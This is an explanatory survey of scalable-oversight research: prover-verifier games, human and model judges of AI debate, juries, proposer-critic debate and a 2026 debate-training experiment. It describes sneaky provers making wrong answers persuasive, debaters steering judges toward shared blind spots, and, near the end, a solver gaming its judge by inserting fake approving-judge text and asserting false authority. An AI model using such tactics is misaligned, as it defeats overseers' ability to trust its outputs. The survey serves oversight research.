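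Kim and Lee define checkability differently from Kirchner and colleagues, who required the prover to be correct on every problem. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation whenever its answer is correct and reject every solution with a wrong answer. They prove that in the game where the verifier commits first, a set of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier meets both requirements.

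The proof assumes that at least one of the verifiers the developers could train is perfect, so it is little evidence about whether a weak verifier can become perfect. The reward used in training also differs from the one in the theorem. The faithful translator loses reward for scoring above average when the solver is wrong, so that it doesn't learn to make wrong answers persuasive.

The experiment used small and fairly old models, with Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. After eight rounds, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time on 1,024 new grade-school problems and lost almost no accuracy.

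| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The last row comes from Kim and Lee's own reproduction of the 2024 method, which changed several details and stopped at round 4. They note that its score may also be low because the prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Letting it reason first might recover some of the accuracy without a translator.

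The evidence that the translations are easier to check is much weaker. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to succeed in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people and instead give sample solutions. In one, the task is to find how many books a library lends over two days if it lends 42 on the first and three times as many on the second. The solver wrote 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator listed 42 and 126 and gave 168 as the answer, leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator listed the same two numbers and gave 126 as the answer.

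Kim and Lee present the faithful version as an improvement because it is short and direct, but it leaves out the one step that separates the right answer from the wrong one, so the reader has to supply it. This is a single example and the missing sum is easy, but on a harder problem, a translator that learned to leave out such steps would defeat the purpose of the scheme. The verifier's quality also matters a great deal, because the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems and a faithful translator passes those errors on.

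### Where the known answers come from

Debate and market making don't need anyone to know the right answer, but neither has a built-in way to correct a judge who is consistently wrong. In Google DeepMind's 2026 debate experiment, for example, the judge is never retrained. A prover-verifier game does correct its verifier, because when the sneaky prover finds a trick that fools it, the next verifier is trained on correctly labeled examples of that trick.

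The developers need problems whose answers they already know, both to train the verifier and to determine whether each prover has done its assigned task. They could use the same problems to train a model directly for correctness and, as the legibility tax shows, get more right answers. The game becomes useful later, when the prover faces a new problem and a small model or a hurried person has to decide whether to accept its answer. Kirchner and colleagues tested this on new problems from the same collection. They hope that training on many subjects with known answers would also make solutions checkable in subjects without them, but they did not test this.

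Sometimes nobody knows the answer to a question, but there is a reliable way to check a proposed one. For example, to check that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18, it is enough to see that 6 divides both and that 6 = 18 − 12, so any number that divides both must also divide 6. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) trains a model to prove such answers to a fixed checking program, so only the prover is trained. An ordinary GPT model found the divisor almost every time but could not prove it to the program. After training on examples of successful proofs, the model could prove 60.3% of its answers, and annotated examples raised this to 96.7%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that the program must not accept a wrong answer from any possible prover, while the model's success in convincing it is measured only on average over the questions asked. However,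 a person has to design the program, which is possible for divisors but much harder for a claim about history or the quality of a research plan.

For those questions, the labels would have to come from people's judgements or from indirect signs, such as whether several solutions agree. Kirchner and colleagues leave such methods to future work. If people wrongly approve an answer, the verifier learns to accept it, the helpful prover earns reward for giving it, and the sneaky prover loses reward for giving it because it is labelled correct. The game would then train the models on people's mistakes, as RLHF does.

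## Human judges: the 2026 study of 507 people and earlier trials

The schemes so far all rely on someone's judgement when there is no answer key, and the theorem about debate assumes a judge who never errs. Since 2022, researchers have been testing whether real people judge better after hearing both sides. In the early trials, judges answered questions about stories they had not read. A study from October 2026 instead asked people about unfamiliar technology and recorded what they believed beforehand.

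### Stories the judge had not read

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write a convincing case for a right answer and for a wrong one. People who had not read the whole text then chose between the two answers, and the arguments did not help them. Neither writer could reply to the other, so the researchers added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). People still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

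Michael and colleagues had more success in their 2023 trial, described earlier, in which human experts did the arguing. Debate's 10-point lead over consultancy was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good). Dishonest consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time. The judges' skill varied a lot. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time.

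When language models did the arguing in the same trial, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. Judges rated the models 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with their opponents' arguments, compared with 2.5 for people. The models were also bad at defending wrong answers, so a lone dishonest consultant reduced judges' accuracy less.

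*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the most persuasive one. People who saw only the question and two possible answers were right 60% of the time, and those who read a debate were right 88% of the time. Model judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. People judged better than models under every procedure tested. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, as expected if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

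Information asymmetry may inflate these gains, because the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that appeared in it. If the question is why a character left home, a debater can give the judge the answer by quoting a line that says her father threw her out, without anyone having to find a flaw in an argument. A judge who has only the question would probably learn something from anyone who had read the story.

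Comparing debate with consultancy removes part of this effect, because a consultant can quote the story too. But a dishonest consultant will leave out the line about the father, which an opponent in a debate would quote. Forcing out hidden evidence is useful, but many supervision problems don't involve any. Someone checking a long proof, for example, usually has all of it but can't follow it. Kenton and colleagues raised this objection in 2024, and when they tried tasks with no hidden text, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

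### Judges with opinions of their own

People judging a story they have never read have little reason to prefer one answer over another. On most other subjects they already have an opinion, and they may keep it whatever the debaters say.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied simpler kinds of supervision, in which people checked the answers of a model they knew to be usually but not always right. After doing research online, participants became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier study with more encouraging results. They concluded that its evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

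For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Over 448 debates and 448 consultancies, debate led to more accurate verdicts in both groups, and people with mainstream beliefs benefited more. Consultancy was also more likely to leave people confidently wrong. Among mainstream participants who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% under consultancy and 9.9% under debate. Each participant judged several claims, so reading about one could have affected their verdict on the next.

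### The October 2026 study

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving each person only one exchange to judge. They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

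Each participant first chose between two general statements, for instance that people have or have not managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. The participant then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, taking three turns each of at most 100 words. Finally, the participant answered the specific question again. In consultancy, Claude Opus 4.5 defended whichever statement the researchers chose.

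In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement was that the country had only supported exploratory research and had given up when the idea proved unviable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde, a British-French supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

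Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with people. In two of them, participants later discussed the question in a chat room. They gave their second answer before this discussion, so the table shows answers before and after the debate or consultancy, without any effect of discussion.

| What participants did | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
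| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

(These groups add up to 493, although the paper gives the total as 507.)

The main result is the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Consultancy hardly changed accuracy, but it raised average confidence from 57 to 73, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. Confidence after a debate gave some indication of accuracy. Debate readers who were at least 85 out of 100 sure were right 75% of the time, although only 28% of participants were that sure.

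The question on a related subtopic was meant to test whether people had changed their minds about the technology or only about one statement. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy on these questions was 58.4% (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), which was not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues argue that the benefit carried over, because this group's accuracy was within a point of the main debate group's. But the uncertainty on that comparison is about 14 points in either direction, so accuracy could have been much lower on the related subtopic.

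### How much of the gain is a return to 50%

The debate group began with 38 right out of 92 (41%), well below the 50% expected from random guessing, while the consultancy group began with 41 right out of 80 (51%). Almost all of the gap came from people who held the wrong general belief. Only 20% of them chose the right specific statement in the debate group, compared with 37.5% in the consultancy group.

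If two confident arguments had confused everyone into guessing, the debate group's accuracy would still have risen to 50%. That would explain 8.7 of the 16.3 points gained. The final result of 53 right out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, which would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

The changed answers suggest that people did more than guess. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer switched away from it. If both groups had been equally likely to switch, the same 23 switches would have produced a net gain of about 4 correct answers, but the actual gain was 15.

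The two discussion groups provide a better check because they read the same kind of debate and answered again on their own. When they are combined with the main debate group, accuracy among the 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Their starting accuracy was close to 50%, so a return to 50% can explain very little of this gain. Reading a debate therefore probably raised accuracy by closer to 10 points than 16.

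It is less certain that debate beat consultancy. Carro and colleagues report a direct test of the difference for model judges but not for people. By their figures, the main debate group finished 8.9 points ahead of the consultancy group, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly three times in ten. Including all 324 debate participants widens the gap to 9.9 points, but chance would still produce a gap that large a little over one time in ten, mainly because only 80 people took part in consultancy. The groups may also have differed in other ways. The researchers describe assigning people at random to subtopics, but not to debate or consultancy. Average pay also differed, at about £11 an hour for consultancy and £17 for the main debate experiment.

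Dividing people by their first answer allows for the different starting points and gives a clearer picture.

| First answer | Right after consultancy | Right after debate (all 324 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 23 of 41 (56%) | 132 of 157 (84%) |
| Wrong | 16 of 39 (41%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |

People corrected their mistakes no more often with debate than with consultancy. Debate did better because far fewer people abandoned a right answer. This is unsurprising, since half the consultants defended a false statement unopposed, and it doesn't show that debate would work better than asking an ordinary assistant.

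Debate may well do worse on questions like these than simply accepting the model's answer, a comparison that Recchia and colleagues recommend making for any method of supervision. Carro and colleagues do not report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have answered correctly, but the older Claude Sonnet 4, one of their "weaker" judges, got about 85% right without a debate, while people who read debates got 59%. A person who could trust either model would do better to ask it, so debate is useful here only if there is some reason not to trust the model.

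The rules may have made lying harder than it would be in practice. A debater defending a false specific statement also had to argue from the false general one, so the debater in the example had to deny that anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A liar free to choose would avoid such a sweeping claim. However, some questions may have been unfair to the honest side, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. For example, the "false" statement about exploratory research was partly true, since the United States paid Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner before cancelling the programme in 1971.

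These debates were also free-form, so each side could make any argument it liked. The debaters did not have to narrow their disagreement to one small claim, as Alice and Bob did with the sum of eight numbers. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, examine how far supervision can rely on this format.

### The same debates with model judges

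Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight language models. The table shows how often each model chose the true statement when the researchers had not told it what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
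| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and only Gemma got significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy under consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%, so its decline was not specific to debate. The title's claim that weaker models do not correct their judgements oversimplifies these results. The larger models had little room to improve, and all of them were far more accurate than the human judges before and after the debates.

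The small models had a simpler problem. They favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true statement's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order. Khan and colleagues had seen the same kind of bias in their model judges and averaged the verdicts over both orders, which stops either side from benefiting but can't make a judge pay attention to the arguments.

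To create model judges that started out wrong, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. This lowered the larger models' starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate raised overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, and both gains were significant. GPT-5.2 barely changed on average because its accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5% with a true belief but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% with a false one.

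It is hard to tell what this shows about persuasion. The instructions told each model to answer from its assigned belief and not its general knowledge, but also to change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. If a model kept giving the wrong answer, the debate may have failed to persuade it, or it may have been following the instruction to answer from its assigned belief.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The models probably knew the facts already, while many of the people did not. If so, some of the human gain also comes from information asymmetry, even though nobody hid a text from the judges. For example, Claude knew about Concorde and could tell the judge. For a judge who already has the facts, the benefit would have to come from better checking. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic improves a model's verdict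 only if the judge treats the criticism as evidence to check.

### When a jury helps

Instead of choosing a better judge, a developer could use several. If three judges make independent errors and each is right with probability *p*, a majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

This gives 65% accuracy for judges who are each right 60% of the time, but 35% for judges who are each right 40% of the time. Voting therefore makes a group that is usually wrong even less accurate.

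Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three, where all members of a group had read the same debate. The votes were the answers participants had given individually, before any discussion. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighted voting gives more influence to confident people, so one person who is 90% confident would outvote two who are 40% and 30% confident. Its accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

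Weighted voting had the best final accuracy of any method tested with people, but it beat a simple majority by only two groups out of 72. Most of the advantage over single judges comes from the arithmetic of combining votes. If each person is right 58.6% of the time, as the 324 participants were after reading a debate, the formula for majority voting predicts 62.8% accuracy for groups of three, almost exactly the observed result. The voting result is also not independent evidence for debate, because it reuses answers from the other experiments.

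Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In the human chat rooms, accuracy went from 63.0% before discussion to 62.2% after, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When each person talked to two models that defended opposite answers, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

The formula works only if the judges' errors are independent, and a dishonest debater has good reason to look for errors they share. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win. If a judge is right about nine claims in ten, a debater who can influence which claim the judge decides will steer towards the tenth, so the judge's average accuracy offers little protection. Three judges with the same blind spot will all vote for the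 lie, but if their blind spots differ, two can outvote the one who is fooled. Voudouris and colleagues therefore think that juries could help if their members are diverse, and that a larger jury with shared biases would not.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models decide whether answers were correct and tried all ten juries of three from a set of five models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, while the best single model was right 89.55% of the time at a third of the cost. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges are worth about as much as two independent ones because their errors are correlated.

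Carro and colleagues' model juries give qualified support to the case for diversity. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of which had been told to hold a false belief, discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Juries of seven drawn from several different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. The reason seems to be conformity. Among the identical judges, those in the minority changed their answer more often when they had been right (16.5%) than when they had been wrong (8.6%). In the mixed juries, 11.1% of minority judges who had been right changed their answer, compared with 27.8% of those who had been wrong. However, the researchers also gave the judges in mixed juries different invented identities, including details such as religion and political affiliation, so either the models or the identities could have made the difference.

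Requiring juries of three identical models to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. This is not strong evidence against forcing a consensus, because Carro and colleagues counted the 4.1% of juries that never agreed as wrong, which could account for most of the fall. They did not try voting with mixed juries, which is in theory the most promising combination. Their debaters also argued for assigned statements and knew nothing about the judges' beliefs, so none of these juries faced a debater looking for a blind spot its members shared.

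## Weak AI judges: when a critic improves the verdict

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2024, with Gemini 1.5 Pro arguing and four models judging, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but the comparison with a judge answering alone was mixed. When the debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't see, every judge except Gemma did better with a debate. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro worse. Debate had a clearer advantage when a model chose which answer to defend and picked a wrong one. Judges caught the mistake much more often if an opponent replied than if the model argued alone.

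These results did not explain why a second model helps some judges and not others. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues proposed an explanation based on a fairer comparison.

### A critic that may agree

The tasks were 976 problems from programming competitions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a model works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Hidden tests supplied the ground truth for the programming problems, and a hidden grid did so for each puzzle. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so there was no information asymmetry.

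1. A model, the proposer, writes an answer.
2. A copy of the same model, the critic, says whether the answer is correct and gives reasons.
3. Both make two speeches. They speak at the same time, so neither can reply to the other until the second speech.
4. The weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct.

Elasky and colleagues call this proposer-critic debate and compare it with open consultancy. It isn't zero-sum, because both models do well if the answer is right and the critic agrees with it. Nobody assigns a model a false answer to defend.

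They chose the tasks carefully because faulty ground truth can make a good critic look bad. In their earlier runs on another programming benchmark, debate seemed to raise the share of wrong answers that judges accepted from 30% to 90%, which they attributed to errors in the benchmark. One task, for example, asked for a series of dates including both end points, but its test required nine dates for 1 to 10 January instead of ten. They also avoided mathematics problems graded only on the final number, because models often reached the right number through bad reasoning.

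### How much the critic helped

A judge that accepts everything will look accurate if most answers are right. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. For each of the two groups,

F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *e*),

where *h* is the number of answers in the group that the judge labelled correctly and *e* is its total number of mistakes. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results.

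With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the proposer, 75 of the 120 puzzle answers were right and 45 were wrong. A judge that accepted all of them would be 62.5% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.38, the average of 0.77 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Under consultancy, the judge accepted 22 wrong answers and rejected one right answer. Its F1 was 148/171 for right answers and 46/69 for wrong ones, which average 0.766. With a debate, it accepted 10 wrong answers and rejected no right ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.906. Compared with consultancy, debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points and accuracy by 11 points.

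| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Share each solves alone | Gain over consultancy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
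| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped in three pairs. In the other two, the differences were within noise, and the experiment would probably have detected a 5-point gain.

The size of the first gain depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace the program on its own, which sometimes backfired. In one case the judge rejected a correct program that both models had endorsed, because of a bug that the previous line of code prevented. Elasky and colleagues tried a simpler prompt without these warnings, and also a larger judge.

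| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Debate scored about 0.84 every time, while consultancy improved. Roughly half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that handicapped the judge when it had no critic. The 7.3 points are a better estimate of what the critic added. Nobody reran the logic puzzles with a simpler prompt, so those gains could be inflated too. With the original prompt, using the larger judge improved consultancy by 11 points, almost as much as adding a critic had. But that judge was as strong as the proposer, and a judge that strong may not be available in scalable oversight.

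Extra text alone does not explain the critic's benefit. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also tried two independent consultants, each defending its own answer. The consultants made no clear difference to the Qwen3.5-35B judge and lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 5.6 points.

### Which mistakes the critic prevented

The logic puzzles show how a defence and a criticism affect a judge differently. These are the numbers of mistakes in about 120 verdicts.

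| What the judge saw | Gemini: wrong answers accepted | Gemini: right answers rejected | Opus: wrong answers accepted | Opus: right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Answer and defence (consultancy) | 22 | 1 | 33 | 3 |
| Answer and critic's opening | 11 | 0 | 23 | 1 |
| Full debate | 10 | 0 | 22 | 1 |

The proposer's defence helped the judges recognise right answers, but it also led them to accept more wrong ones. With a critic, the judges still recognised the right answers and accepted far fewer wrong ones than under consultancy. The same happened in the programming pair that improved, where wrong acceptances fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts and wrong rejections stayed at about 3.5%.

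The result for Opus looks different when debate is compared with plain RLAIF (the table's first row). In that comparison, the critic mainly stopped the judge from rejecting right answers. The judge accepted slightly more wrong answers with a debate (22) than without any argument (19). It made far fewer mistakes overall with debate, but wrong acceptances do more harm in training, so a developer might reasonably hesitate between the two.

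### When the critic has something to add

In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them. It solved 60–74% of the problems but classified 76–91% of the proposed answers correctly. This was also true of the two pairs that didn't improve, so easier checking doesn't guarantee that a critic will help, and it can't explain why only the other three pairs improved.

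Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to improve the verdict. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does from the answer alone, and the judge must check the criticism instead of just repeating it.

The first part fits the results well. The reported error rates imply that the critic's macro-F1 was about 19, 16 and 12 points higher than the judge's in the three pairs that improved. The critic's lead was under 1 point in the pair with Qwen3-4B, and the gpt-oss critic scored about 6 points below its judge. The first part may also explain why debate helped the larger judge models so little in Carro and colleagues' study, since those judges were usually right before they read anything.

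For the second part, Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done any checking of its own. Among correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had checked in 82% of cases under consultancy but only 31% after a debate. For Qwen3-4B, the rate was 67% under consultancy and 53% after a debate. In the three successful pairs, the rate after a debate was at least 91%. No person has verified these classifications. The gpt-oss judge was about as accurate after debates as under consultancy despite checking much less, so the measure may not capture what makes a verdict reliable.

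The experiment can't show that both parts are necessary, because they failed in the same two pairs. A judge that copied every verdict of a much better critic would also improve. In the successful pairs, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's. A developer who trusted the critic could use its verdicts without the judge. Checking becomes essential when the critic might mislead the judge, but the experiment hardly tested that case because these critics hadn't been trained to win.

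Five pairs are also too few to establish the first part. An irrelevant measure would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairs above the other two, and Elasky and colleagues considered several measures before finding one that fitted. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones. In addition, if a judge does badly without a critic for any reason, such as a poor prompt, both the critic's lead and the benefit of debate will tend to look larger. The condition is therefore a hypothesis to test on new pairs.

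In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the work, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recommend two quick checks before using debate: measuring whether the critic beats the judge on a small sample of problems with known answers, and reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks what the critic says.

The post's examples show why the transcripts are worth reading in full. In its example of success, a program had to build a tree of *n* points with a given total, but accepted some totals too small to be possible. The post credits the critic with pointing this out. In the full transcript, the critic endorsed the program. While preparing its speech, the critic worked out the true minimum and noticed the problem, but kept defending the program because its instructions forbade changing sides. The judge then tried an impossible total and rejected the program. So under these rules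 too, a model can defend a false answer if it picks the wrong side at the start.

The post's example of failure has a similar discrepancy. The post says the judge ignored a correct objection that a program fails when the input is 0, but the program has a line that handles 0 correctly, and the critic had described different code. The judge was right to dismiss the objection but wrong to accept the program, which failed the hidden tests. Two examples don't overturn results from hundreds of problems, but neither shows a judge responding to a sound criticism the way the post describes.

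### One criticism or a longer argument

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. Using a single criticism also cut the cost per puzzle from about $1.55 to $0.76 with Opus and from about $0.49 to $0.13 with Gemini. Kenton and colleagues had found no significant effect when they cut debates from three turns to one, and Khan and colleagues had reported the same for questions about stories.

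This weakens the practical case for long debates, but it doesn't contradict the theory. A dispute over a short program or a small grid needs less narrowing than the one over the sum of eight numbers did, because the judge can see all of it and the critic can point to the fault. Further rounds are useful when the full argument would be too long to write. None of the arguments in these experiments were that long, and the free-form speeches were not designed to narrow a dispute.

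A reply can also protect a correct answer from a false objection. In one programming debate, the critic traced a correct program but skipped a line that reduced a counter, and concluded that it would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the skipped line. The critic repeated its faulty trace, but the judge could now check whether it had left out that line.

Such replies could do little to improve the results. The Qwen3.5-122B critic objected to a right answer in only 3.5% of problems. In another 7.2% it endorsed a wrong answer, and a rebuttal was unlikely to help there because both models agreed. False objections were more common in the pair with Qwen3-4B, at 10.7%. Adding the speeches in that pair helped the proposer whether or not it was right, leading the judge to accept about 39 more right answers and about 37 more wrong ones.

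A critic trained to win might raise false objections more often and make them harder to detect, so rebuttals could matter more. Elasky and colleagues measured only verdicts on untrained models and left open whether rebuttals are valuable during training.

### When the judge is much weaker

The judges in these pairs were only moderately weaker than the models they supervised. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect of a wider gap. It measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' responses. Under Elo, a system from chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven.

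In these debates, better models were better judges but hardly more successful debaters, as one would expect when both sides improve together. This is encouraging because stronger debaters don't cancel out the advantage of a stronger judge. On one of the four question sets, however, better models were barely better judges either.

At a gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time. The estimates for their other three games, finding a hidden killer, detecting sabotaged code and containing an AI in a simulated company, were 13.5%, 10.0% and 9.4%. Debate's lead means little, because a judge who guesses at random between two answers is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's estimated rate was less than 2 points better than guessing. As the gap grew further, it levelled off near 50%, which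 is no better than guessing.

These rates are projections from fitted lines. The models in the experiments spanned only 274 Elo points, so no debate tested a gap of 400. The rates also assume a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, that model oversees the next, and every step has to succeed.

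## Training models by debate: the 2026 DeepMind experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which models were trained on the judge's verdicts, unlike the models that argued in the earlier tests. They trained a model with only a judge, trained it again with the same judge and a critic, and measured how many new problems it could solve in each case.

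### One model in two roles

The problems were like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The researchers trained on half of them and tested on the other half. They had the true answers but left them out of the reward, because debate is meant for tasks where nobody would have them.

The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both solver and critic. As the solver, it reasoned privately and then wrote a solution. As the critic, it read the solution, reasoned privately and wrote a short criticism. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained. It read all the visible text and decided whether the solver's final answer was correct. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was supervising a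 stronger one.

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest of one point. If six verdicts favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Bad formatting and criticisms that exceeded the run's limit of 50, 100 or 150 words incurred penalties. The lone-judge runs had no critic, but the solver's reward was still its share of the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues also trained the policy on the true answers, to estimate the best result they could hope for from a judge.

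After training, the developers would use only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the exchange. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers.

### Accuracy with and without the critic

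Under the lone judge, the reward kept rising while accuracy rose briefly, peaked and then fell. The judge also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge's verdicts always match the truth, 0 if they are unrelated to it and −1 if they are always wrong. The formula is

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)],

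where *TP* and *FN* are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the same numbers for wrong answers. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. If the solver then becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96 and the coefficient falls to 0.20.

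The solver's main trick was to add text to its solution that imitated an approving judge or a critic who could find no fault. About 90% of its solutions contained such text 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also wrote with great authority, skipped steps and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

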